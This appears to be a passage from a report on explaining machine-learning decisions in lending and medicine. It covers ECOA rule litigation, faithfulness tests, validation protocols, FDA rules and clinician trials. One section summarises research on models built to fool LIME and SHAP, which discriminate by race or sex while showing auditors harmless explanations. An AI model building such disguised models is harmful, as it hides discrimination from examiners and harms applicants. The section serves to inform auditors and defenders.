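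Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed one of them in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. FinRegLab tested SolasAI's tools, among others. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders are subject to the new rule while the case continues (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026).

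The main dispute is over the text of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The CFPB reads this as covering only intentional differences in treatment, and considers following the statute more important than the old rule's long history. The NCLC counters that the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in employment law to cover discriminatory effects, and that Congress modelled ECOA on that approach. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the CFPB cannot win just by showing that its interpretation is reasonable.

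According to National Law Review's *NFHA Amends Challenge to CFPB’s Regulation B Rule*, the plaintiffs also added a procedural claim on 11 August, after the CFPB produced its records. They allege that the agency was legally required to consult other federal regulators before proposing the rule and did not. In the final rule, the CFPB refers to having "consulted or offered to consult" them. If the court overturned the rule on this ground alone, the CFPB could repeat the process and reissue the same text.

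The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. The NCLC, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). In the Washington case, the CFPB has asked the judge to uphold the rule, arguing that the challenge is largely about policy disagreements (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). Written arguments there are due to end on 12 January 2027. If either court restores the effects test, a lender that stops measuring gaps between groups now could have to reconstruct months of decisions.

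## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

A lender can check a predicted default against what the customer later did, but no later event shows whether missed payments added 15 points to her score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that the true importance of each input is typically unavailable where people use post hoc methods. The model's code does not supply it either, because each input's share also depends on the reference the analyst chooses and on a convention for dividing joint effects. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups, where nobody can prove which of two sensible groupings is correct.

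A validator can test an explanation by checking what it implies. If high card utilisation raised an applicant's score, lowering it should bring the score down. Such tests can expose a false explanation but can't prove an explanation true.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

A removal test requires the model, a set of explained cases and a replacement value for each input. The validator replaces the input that the explanation ranks first, rescores the applicant, then replaces the next input as well, and so on down the ranking. If the ranking is right, the score should fall early.

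The applicant from the three-fact example scored 60 points above the reference because of high utilisation, missed payments and a short credit history. Removing these facts one at a time and adding up the points that remain above the reference after each removal gives a simple measure of how true an explanation is to the model, with a lower total being better.

| Order of removal | Points left after one removal | Points left after two | Total |
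|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, utilisation, history (the SHAP ranking) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Utilisation, missed payments, history | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| History, missed payments, utilisation | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Average of all six orders | 30 | 11.7 | 41.7 |

The SHAP ranking does much better than a random one, but the test used the same reference applicant as the explanation, which favours SHAP. A validator should repeat the test with other replacement values, such as those of similar customers.

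The test can also reject a true explanation. Suppose a model adds a total of 40 points if an applicant has a bankruptcy, a court judgment, or both. If an applicant has both, removing either one changes nothing, although each was enough to add the points. The validator has to remove the two together to see their effect.

Some researchers prefer to delete the top-ranked inputs from the training data and retrain the model, which avoids scoring odd combinations of values. Krishna and colleagues object that people who use explanations often have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model, which may recover the lost information from correlated inputs. Retraining is therefore a reasonable way to compare explanation methods in a laboratory, but it is poorly suited to checking why a particular model refused a particular person.

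### Planting a known cause

A validator can test an explanation method against a rule she has chosen. She takes data on the bank's real applicants, replaces their outcomes with ones generated by a rule such as "default if utilisation is above 60% and there are two missed payments", and trains the bank's usual type of model on the result. She then measures how often the explanation method ranks the two inputs in the rule highest. Because the applicants are real, the correlations between inputs stay realistic.

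She first has to check that the model learned the rule. If it instead relies on something correlated with missed payments, an explanation that leaves out missed payments may be correct.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that labelled criminal defendants as high-risk purely by race. For one defendant, LIME passed the test by giving race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other input zero. But a rule that uses one or two inputs is much easier to recover than a credit model with a hundred weak effects. The study also shows that a tool can pass on an undisguised model and fail on one designed to mislead it.

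### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check in 2018, for methods that highlight parts of an image. The validator replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, or retrains the model on shuffled outcomes, and explains the same cases again. She then compares the two sets of explanations, for example by correlating their rankings. If they are much the same, the method is describing the input rather than what the model learned. For boosted trees, which have no weights to scramble in the same way, she can shuffle the outcomes and retrain.

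This check can rule out bad methods, but it can't show which of two reasonable ones is better. Bordt and colleagues also show how little a person can tell by looking at an explanation. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier again on random labels. The SHAP plots for the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may still have described both models correctly, since a model trained on random labels also computes something from its inputs. But a validator would be wrong to take a sensible-looking plot as evidence that the model had learned something sensible.

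### Repeating the run and changing the input

Stability tests need only the model, the explanation method and some cases. The validator explains each case several times with different random seeds, then changes an input slightly, such as adding or subtracting €1 of income, and explains the case again. The score is the share of pairs of explanations with the same first reason, or the same four reasons. The reruns by Hwang and colleagues were a stability test.

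A method that always gives "missed payments" as the reason would pass a stability test, so passing means little without one of the other tests. Similar applicants should also sometimes get different explanations, such as applicants at 59.9% and 60.1% utilisation when the model adds 20 points above 60%. The validator should therefore compare only pairs of similar applicants whose scores are nearly equal.

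She can also retrain the model with a new seed and see whether the explanation changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful (it reflects the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it ranks every input, without ties). Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. Training can then produce two equally good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to place income higher for the first model and the ratio higher for the second, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't tie the two inputs.

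A proof-checking program verified the argument, which guards against logical errors but not doubtful assumptions. The impossibility result assumes little beyond the existence of two such models. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%, which they regard as a lower bound because their survey would have missed many milder cases.

A US lender's adverse action notice may depend on the random seed used to train the model, but that doesn't make the notice false. The law requires the lender to say why this model refused this applicant. If the model relied on income, then "income" is accurate, even though another seed would have produced a model that relied on a different input. The dependence on the seed is a bigger problem for general claims, such as when a bank tells its board that income is the main driver of default, or concludes that an input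 is not a proxy for race because it ranked low after a single training run.

The proposed fix is to train at least 25 models, average their importance scores, and report inputs as tied when the averages cannot separate them. If a bank does this but lends using a single model, its explanations no longer describe the model it uses. It could avoid this by lending based on the average output of all the models. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging an applicant's Shapley values across the models then explains that average output exactly, provided that every model uses the same reference and output scale.

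One proposed test for ties in a feature ranking uses at least five retrained models. Suppose missed payments exceed utilisation in importance by 4, −2, 5, −1 and 3 points in five models. The mean difference is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so the test statistic is 1.8 ÷ (3.1 ÷ √5), or 1.3. This is below the test's threshold of 1.96, so the validator reports a tie. With 25 models and the same mean and standard deviation, the statistic would be 2.9 and the validator would no longer report a tie. Utilisation would still rank above missed payments in about 28% of individual models if the differences follow a bell curve. Because the test only assesses the average ranking, a validator who cares about a single deployed model should also report how many of the retrained models reverse the order.

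### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared whether the methods listed the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same direction of effect.

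The researchers turned these answers into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations A and B have in common:

$$\text{agreement}(A,B,k) = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Suppose two methods explain the same refusal, and each gives its four most important inputs:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (raises risk) | Missed payments (raises risk) |
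| 2 | Utilisation (raises risk) | Recent credit inquiries (raises risk) |
| 3 | Income (raises risk) | Utilisation (lowers risk) |
| 4 | Length of credit history (raises risk) | Time in job (raises risk) |

The two methods share two of four inputs, missed payments and utilisation, so feature agreement is 0.5. Only missed payments has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. Sign agreement is also 0.25, because the methods disagree about the direction of utilisation. If the lender printed all four reasons, the applicant's letter would be very different depending on which method the lender used.

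Whether an agreement of 0.5 is high depends on the number of inputs. Two random lists of four drawn from 20 inputs have an average agreement of 0.2. In one of their main experiments, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two such lists share at least three inputs, so agreement could not fall below 0.6. This floor is probably part of the reason they found feature agreement somewhat higher than most of their other measures.

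Disagreement was common across four datasets and six explanation methods. It tended to be stronger for a neural network than for logistic regression, and stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on the data about defendants, which has seven. Some pairs of methods agreed consistently, but they were similar methods that use the same gradients (the output's sensitivity to each input), so a validator learns little more from their agreement than from one of them alone.

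The team then showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked the sampling version of SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation fitted intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to settle the disagreements, five had no way to settle them, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

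Choosing the intuitive explanation is especially risky in an audit. If one method indicates that a credit model relies on sex and another indicates that it relies on income, an auditor who follows her intuition would choose income and discard the kind of finding the audit was meant to detect.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way of training models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. A developer could then choose a model whose explanations depend less on the method used. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, and a validator who relied on disagreement as a warning would lose that warning.

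### Models built to look harmless

Slack and colleagues tested whether a dishonest institution could hide discrimination from an examiner who uses standard tools. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP feed a model artificial cases, many of which don't resemble real people. The researchers used this difference to build models that based their decisions on race or sex for real people and on a harmless input for the artificial cases. The tools then attributed the decisions mostly to the harmless input.

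"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested models built to hide their reliance on a protected trait, using data about defendants, crime rates in communities and German loan applicants. LIME ranked a harmless input first, in place of the protected trait, in every held-out case from the first two datasets and in 91% of the loan cases. SHAP did the same in 84% of the defendant cases, 100% of the community cases and 85% of the loan cases. When the model used two harmless inputs, SHAP was harder to fool and still ranked race first for about a third of the defendants. The models built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased model in only 75% to 91% of held-out cases.

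The study shows that a clean explanation doesn't prove a model is fair, though it doesn't show that lenders use this attack. Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP barely affected the attack, but models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so checking with a different method is more useful than rerunning the same one. An examiner with access to the source code could find the disguise there. If a model decides on sex alone, it approves nearly everyone of one sex and nobody of the other, which she would notice by counting approvals. A subtler bias would need more careful statistics. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a fix for the explanation methods, almost six years after the attack appeared.

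### Can the lender's own explanation settle a dispute?

Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender needs no such trick, because it can choose both the model and the method that explains it. The choice of model is harder to police. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients who received the same prediction from both. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted model also worked for logistic regression. A lender with two equally accurate models can deploy the one with the more convenient explanations, and an examiner would find it hard to say why that choice was wrong.

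They advise ignoring the explanation and testing the model's decisions, because an examiner has to query the model to tell whether the explanation has anything to do with it, and once she can query it, she no longer needs the explanation. Full access to the code and training data would only let her also rule out deliberate manipulation of the explanation.

Regulators can fix the explanation method in advance, as the commentary on Regulation B partly does for US lenders. But a lender can still choose a model with that method in mind, and anyone who wants to fool the examiner's tool will know which tool it is. Fixing the method therefore works best if the examiner also runs checks that the lender can't predict.

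Another reply is to give examiners limited or full access to the model. In the limited arrangement that Bordt and colleagues describe, the examiner submits hypothetical applicants, and the lender computes the answers in private and returns them. The examiner has to trust that the answers came from the model that made the real decisions, but she can test this by including past applicants among her queries and comparing the answers with the scores on file. Full access removes the problem but requires staff and expertise that many supervisors lack, and Bordt and colleagues concede that testing a system built by a large team might be close to impossible in practice.

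The auditor can also run her own counterfactual tests. If a letter gives missed payments as the reason for a refusal, she can set them to zero and rescore the applicant. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests resemble explanation methods, but think it matters that the examiner designs them. Their claim that explanations become useless goes too far here, because the letter gives the auditor a specific statement to check. Without it, she would have to search all the inputs for something wrong. Their case is much stronger for discrimination, where a lender has no incentive to supply the incriminating statement.

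They recommend readable models where society wants lenders to have no discretion, but they knew of no research on how such models hold up when the provider is an adversary.

Some banks have also begun to doubt that validators should concentrate on how a model works. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at meetings in late 2025 said the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI, and wanted more testing and monitoring of outcomes. Firms have an interest in lighter duties to explain, but Bordt and colleagues also recommend direct testing. The two proposals differ in who would do the testing, which matters because a bank that tests its own outcomes and reports the results has the same freedom to choose what to show as one that explains its own decisions.

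### Project Noor

*Project Noor* aims to build tools for supervisors who want to run their own tests. The Hong Kong centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, leads the project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. One version of the project page also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

The partners plan a prototype that combines explanation methods with risk analysis. Supervisors could use it to verify a model's transparency, assess its fairness and test its robustness, for example by checking whether similar customers get similar treatment. The hub is pursuing the project because new rules require high-risk financial AI to be explainable and auditable, but supervisors have no common, practical guide for checking it.

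An independent tool would answer part of Bordt and colleagues' objection, because the examiner would choose the method instead of the bank. The prototype won't set standards, and banks remain responsible for explaining their models. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that the partners also planned to involve the banking industry over 12 months. This could help the partners test the tool on realistic models, but banks would also learn how it works. The project page, last updated in August 2025, describes the work as ongoing and reports no results, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the tool would work on a model like those that Slack and colleagues built.

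### A validation protocol for a credit model's explanations

Even without a common playbook, a validator can combine the tests above, as long as she is independent of the team that built the model and writes down the thresholds before she sees any results. The figures below, which no regulator prescribes, are starting points for a model with about 20 inputs and letters that give up to four reasons.

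Before testing, the lender records the model version, the explanation method with all its settings, and the table of reason codes. The validator then draws 500 past refusals at random, plus separate samples of applicants near the cut-off and applicants from small groups that a random draw might miss.

| Test | Threshold set in advance | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore past applicants and compare with the scores on file | Every score matches, apart from rounding | Stop, because the lender has supplied the wrong model or incomplete records |
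| Recompute the explanations from the recorded settings | Shares match those on file and add up to the gap from the reference | Correct the record or the software, then check the letters already sent |
| Plant a known cause in the bank's data | The planted inputs are among the top four in 95% of cases | Reject the method for this type of model |
| Retrain on shuffled outcomes | Average top-four agreement with the real explanations is below 0.4 | Find out whether the explanations reflect the data more than the model |
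| Reset the stated reasons to their reference values | The score falls more than with four other inputs chosen at random in 95% of cases | Test inputs in pairs; if the reasons still fail, stop using them in letters |
| Rerun with new seeds and make tiny changes to inputs | The first reason stays the same in 95% of pairs with nearly equal scores | Use more reference cases or an exact method, and treat near-equal reasons as tied |
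| Retrain with at least five new seeds | No pair of inputs in a report to the board or supervisor changes order | Report the pair as tied, or group the inputs |
| Compare with a method of a different kind | Top-four agreement is at least 0.5 | Reset each disputed input and rescore the applicant |
| Compare approval rates and matched applicants across protected groups | A gap that the lender's lawyers have fixed for each market | Investigate the model itself, however harmless its explanations look |

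The first test has to be run before the others, because their results don't apply to the lender's decisions if they were run on a different model. A failure in the retraining test affects general claims about what drives risk but does not by itself make any letter wrong. The validator also has to read the reason-code table, which none of these tests covers.

The reliability of a pass threshold depends on the sample size. A measured pass rate of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points with 500 refusals but about ten points with 20, so a method that fails one applicant in seven could easily pass with the smaller sample.

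The lender must not be able to repeat the tests until it passes. After each failure, the validator records the result, the lender makes and documents one change, and the validator tests again with the same thresholds on refusals that neither side has used before. If the explanations fail a second time, the lender should try a different explanation method. If that also fails, it should replace the model with a simpler one, as the international insurance supervisors suggest where explanation tools fall short. In the meantime, the lender must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, so loan officers may have to decide the affected applications themselves and record why.

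## Explanations in clinical use

A clinician may see an explanation while she is still deciding what to do, and can disagree with the software, whereas a lender usually explains a refusal after making it. Developers and researchers also use explanations to look for faults in a model, and an investigator may want one after a patient has been harmed. An explanation that suits one of these uses may not suit another. In the US, explanations can also help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software.

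### Software that escapes device regulation

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet all four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
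- It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, software that reads an X-ray is a device no matter how well its maker explains the output. Decision support software for patients is also a device, because the exclusion covers only tools for professionals.

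The agency interprets the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may take another approach that still allows independent review. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
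- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, with a warning about missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

These recommendations also apply to complex and proprietary software, so a developer cannot plead trade secrecy to the FDA the way CK's credit scorer did in Austria. To avoid information overload, the agency wants developers to put what matters most for the decision first and offer further detail as appropriate. It notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

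In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the label states its purpose, users and patients. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the clinician is not told which information from the record the software considers or which key variables are behind a recommendation. She also lacks details about the data, such as breast density and how the cases were spread across sites, that would show whether the results apply to her patients. By contrast, software that matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment options in a named guideline can qualify as non-device software if it shows how the patient's data meet the guideline's criteria.

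The fourth criterion concerns what a clinician can review, and the FDA sets no test of whether the displayed basis matches the model's computation. A developer could list the five inputs with the largest SHAP shares, and a clinician could check that they make medical sense, but she could not detect a poor choice of reference or an unfaithful method. This limitation matters a great deal for a model made of several hundred trees, but hardly at all for a tool that applies a published guideline, because she can follow the guideline herself.

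The FDA's guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, among the approaches a developer might have to summarise, so the law firm Covington exaggerates slightly in calling it silent on AI. But the agency does not explain how an opaque model could meet the fourth criterion.

### What the FDA relaxed, and what it kept for urgent decisions

The January text replaced 2022 guidance that developers had criticised as stricter than the statute. Covington and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* compare the two versions.

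| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Failed the third criterion | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Risk scores | Generally ruled out | Allowed in some examples, such as cardiovascular risk based on blood pressure, smoking and a blood test |
| Medical information about a patient | What clinicians commonly discuss | Also other relevant information that well-understood and accepted sources support |
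| Time-critical decisions | Failed the third criterion | Fail the fourth criterion |

The FDA could reverse the change on single recommendations without action by Congress, because it has kept its reading of the statute and only chosen not to enforce it in these cases. It also has not defined "clinically appropriate", so an examiner might later dispute a developer's medical judgement that only one antibiotic suits a patient.

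The FDA changed its reasoning on urgent decisions but kept the result. It now argues that a clinician with little time cannot review the basis for a recommendation, however good the explanation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which it says increases under time pressure. Cooley objects that the agency still supports this concern with a single 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute. The clinician trials described below are better grounds for concern about over-reliance, although they do not test how urgency affects it.

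The FDA lists software that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. The alert that Melissa Beebe doubted came from this kind of software, so a better explanation on her screen would not exempt it from device rules. The FDA has set no general time limit for predictions. It would not enforce device rules against some software that predicts cardiovascular events, but it would if the software predicted an event within 24 hours. It also would not enforce them against a tool that estimates mortality 90 days after a lung transplant, but it would if the tool predicted death in hospital from near real-time measurements. Many tools fall between these examples, such as one that predicts a patient's deterioration over the next week.

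### Rules for AI that is a device

Once software counts as a device, its maker must show that the whole product is safe and effective, rather than that a clinician can review each recommendation. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what makers should submit to show this. It defines transparency as making important information both accessible and functionally comprehensible. It also notes that many models are opaque and can depend on correlations that may not correspond to plausible biological mechanisms.

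Under the draft, a maker would describe the inputs and outputs, how AI contributes to the intended use, who will interpret the output and where the output enters the clinical workflow. If users can switch a heat map on or off, the maker would list that setting and explain who controls it and how it could affect decisions. The draft thus treats an explanation as a part of the product that can itself change care. A maker that built on someone else's pretrained model would also explain how it obtained the model and what data the model was trained on. DLA Piper (2025) finds it unclear what a maker should do if that information is unavailable.

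The draft was still not final in the autumn of 2026. The FDA had put it on the lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that on 1 October the agency made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final and covers plans that let a maker get specified model changes authorised in advance.

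Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, with no exemption for recommendations that a clinician can review. Such software is usually in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, an independent certification organisation must assess the maker's conformity before sale. The regulation requires clinical evidence and instructions for use, but prescribes no explanation method. The AI Act's requirements for interpretable output and human oversight will apply from August 2028 to devices with AI that need this outside assessment.

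### How a saliency map turns a scan into a heat map

Device makers and researchers often explain an image network's output with a saliency map, a coloured layer that marks the regions that most influenced it. Integrated Gradients produces such a map by comparing a scan with a reference image. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2017) is another widely used method.

Grad-CAM starts from the last layer of the network that still has a spatial layout. This layer contains many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, and each responds to a different visual pattern. The software first works out how sensitive the score for a disease, y, is to each cell of feature map A^k. It averages these sensitivities over the map's Z cells to get the map's weight:

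$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Finally, it enlarges the small grid to the size of the scan and adds colour. Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. Map A has a weight of 0.5, so its pattern raises the pneumonia score, and map B has a weight of −1, so its pattern lowers it.

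| Part of the scan | Map A | Map B | 0.5 × A − 1 × B | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The heat map highlights the right half of the scan but omits the strongest effect, the evidence against pneumonia in the upper left. A radiologist would therefore see no difference between that region and the lower left, where the network found no evidence. Software also usually scales the colours to each scan's own maximum, so a bright red patch can represent weak evidence.

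The map is also coarse. A common network reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is about 5 cm wide, and a 1 cm nodule would fill roughly a twenty-fifth of its area. The smooth edges a clinician sees come from enlarging the map, not from the network.

### Comparing the maps with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the scans, and the researchers compared each method's maps with these outlines. They used the markings of three other radiologists as a human benchmark.

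They used two measures. Intersection over union divides the area where the map and the outline overlap by the total area they cover. If a map highlights 150 pixels, the outline covers 100 and they share 50, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The hit rate records only whether the hottest point of the map lies inside the outline, so the same map could score a hit.

Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. The maps were also poor at locating support devices such as tubes and lines, even though the network detected them very well, so accurate detection does not guarantee a usable map.

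A map may match a radiologist's outline poorly either because the method misrepresents the network or because the network depends on something outside the outline. Saporta and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two, and in the second case the map would be correctly showing what the network uses. Their result is enough to rule out using these maps to show a clinician exactly where a finding is, but it does not settle how faithfully they represent the network.

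In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They measured how well the maps located abnormalities, checked whether the maps changed when the networks' weights were scrambled, and compared the maps of separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one test.

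### Finding a faulty model

Explanations have been more useful to researchers investigating models than to clinicians at the bedside. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the training images of infected patients often came from different collections than those of everyone else. Any feature that revealed an image's source therefore also predicted the disease.

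Researchers trained networks on chest X-rays and got almost perfect results on held-out images from the same sources, but much worse results on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left and right. The team then trained a second kind of network to alter an X-ray until it resembled the other class, which showed similar differences. They also edited the regions that the maps had made them suspect and measured how much the output changed, so their conclusion did not depend on the maps being faithful.

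Researchers can also bring physicians into such an audit. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, examined five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes. For each classifier, they generated pairs of nearly identical skin images that received different predictions, and dermatologists described how the images in each pair differed. The classifiers used features that dermatologists also use, such as patterns of pigment in the lesion, as well as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

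A heat map probably could not have revealed that second finding, because colour balance is a property of the whole image rather than of any one region. The dermatologists could name it because they compared two images. Unlike Beebe, they were judging the classifier across many cases, with no patient waiting.

These audits worked partly because the auditors knew what a shortcut might look like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the auditor does not know what to look for. They trained models on images with planted artefacts, so that they knew which models relied on the artefacts, and checked whether explanations revealed this. The methods failed when the artefact was barely visible, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a model relied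 on an artefact when it did not. An auditor can therefore treat a suspicious map as a reason to investigate, but cannot conclude that a model is free of shortcuts because its maps look normal.

### Helping a clinician decide

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were.

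Two cases had no AI input and served as the baseline. Six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The biased model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, heart failure in patients with a high body mass index, and COPD when the X-ray was blurred. The ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's predictions either alone or with a heat map on the X-ray.

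Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their diagnoses. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect could be zero. The biased model's maps could highlight bone or soft tissue instead of the lungs, but participants mostly did not act on this warning sign.

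The study has limits that matter for its use today. Its participants were generalists rather than radiologists, and they answered an online survey instead of treating patients. The only explanations it tested were heat maps, which showed where something influenced the output but not what it was, so a clinician had to guess that highlighted bone pointed to old age.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of visual explanation among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with AI advice. One highlighted a region of the patient's scan, and the other showed typical examples of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the highlighted region were correct 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Highlighting was the more convincing format, but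 it helped only when the advice was right. The cases with wrong advice may also have been harder, so the AI's errors may not fully explain the low accuracy.

Language models can state reasons in words, which a clinician can check against the patient. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned radiologists to receive no support, a diagnosis alone, a list of competing diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and collected 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no support, 7.2% compared with a diagnosis alone, and 9.7% compared with the list of competing diagnoses, although the list seems closer to how doctors are taught to think.

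This is the clearest evidence in favour of explanations at the point of decision, and it seems at odds with Jabbour and colleagues' result. The difference may be that a radiologist can check a written reason, such as "the lesion has a smooth border and contains fat", against the scan and reject it, whereas a red patch contains no claim to check. The written reasons can help her even if they don't faithfully reflect how the model reached its output, because she is checking the patient and not the model.

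Written reasons can also mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half had access to advice without errors, and the other half had access to advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The trial shows that training did not remove the risk of being misled by wrong advice, but it does not show whether the accompanying reasons made the errors more persuasive, because no group received bare diagnoses.

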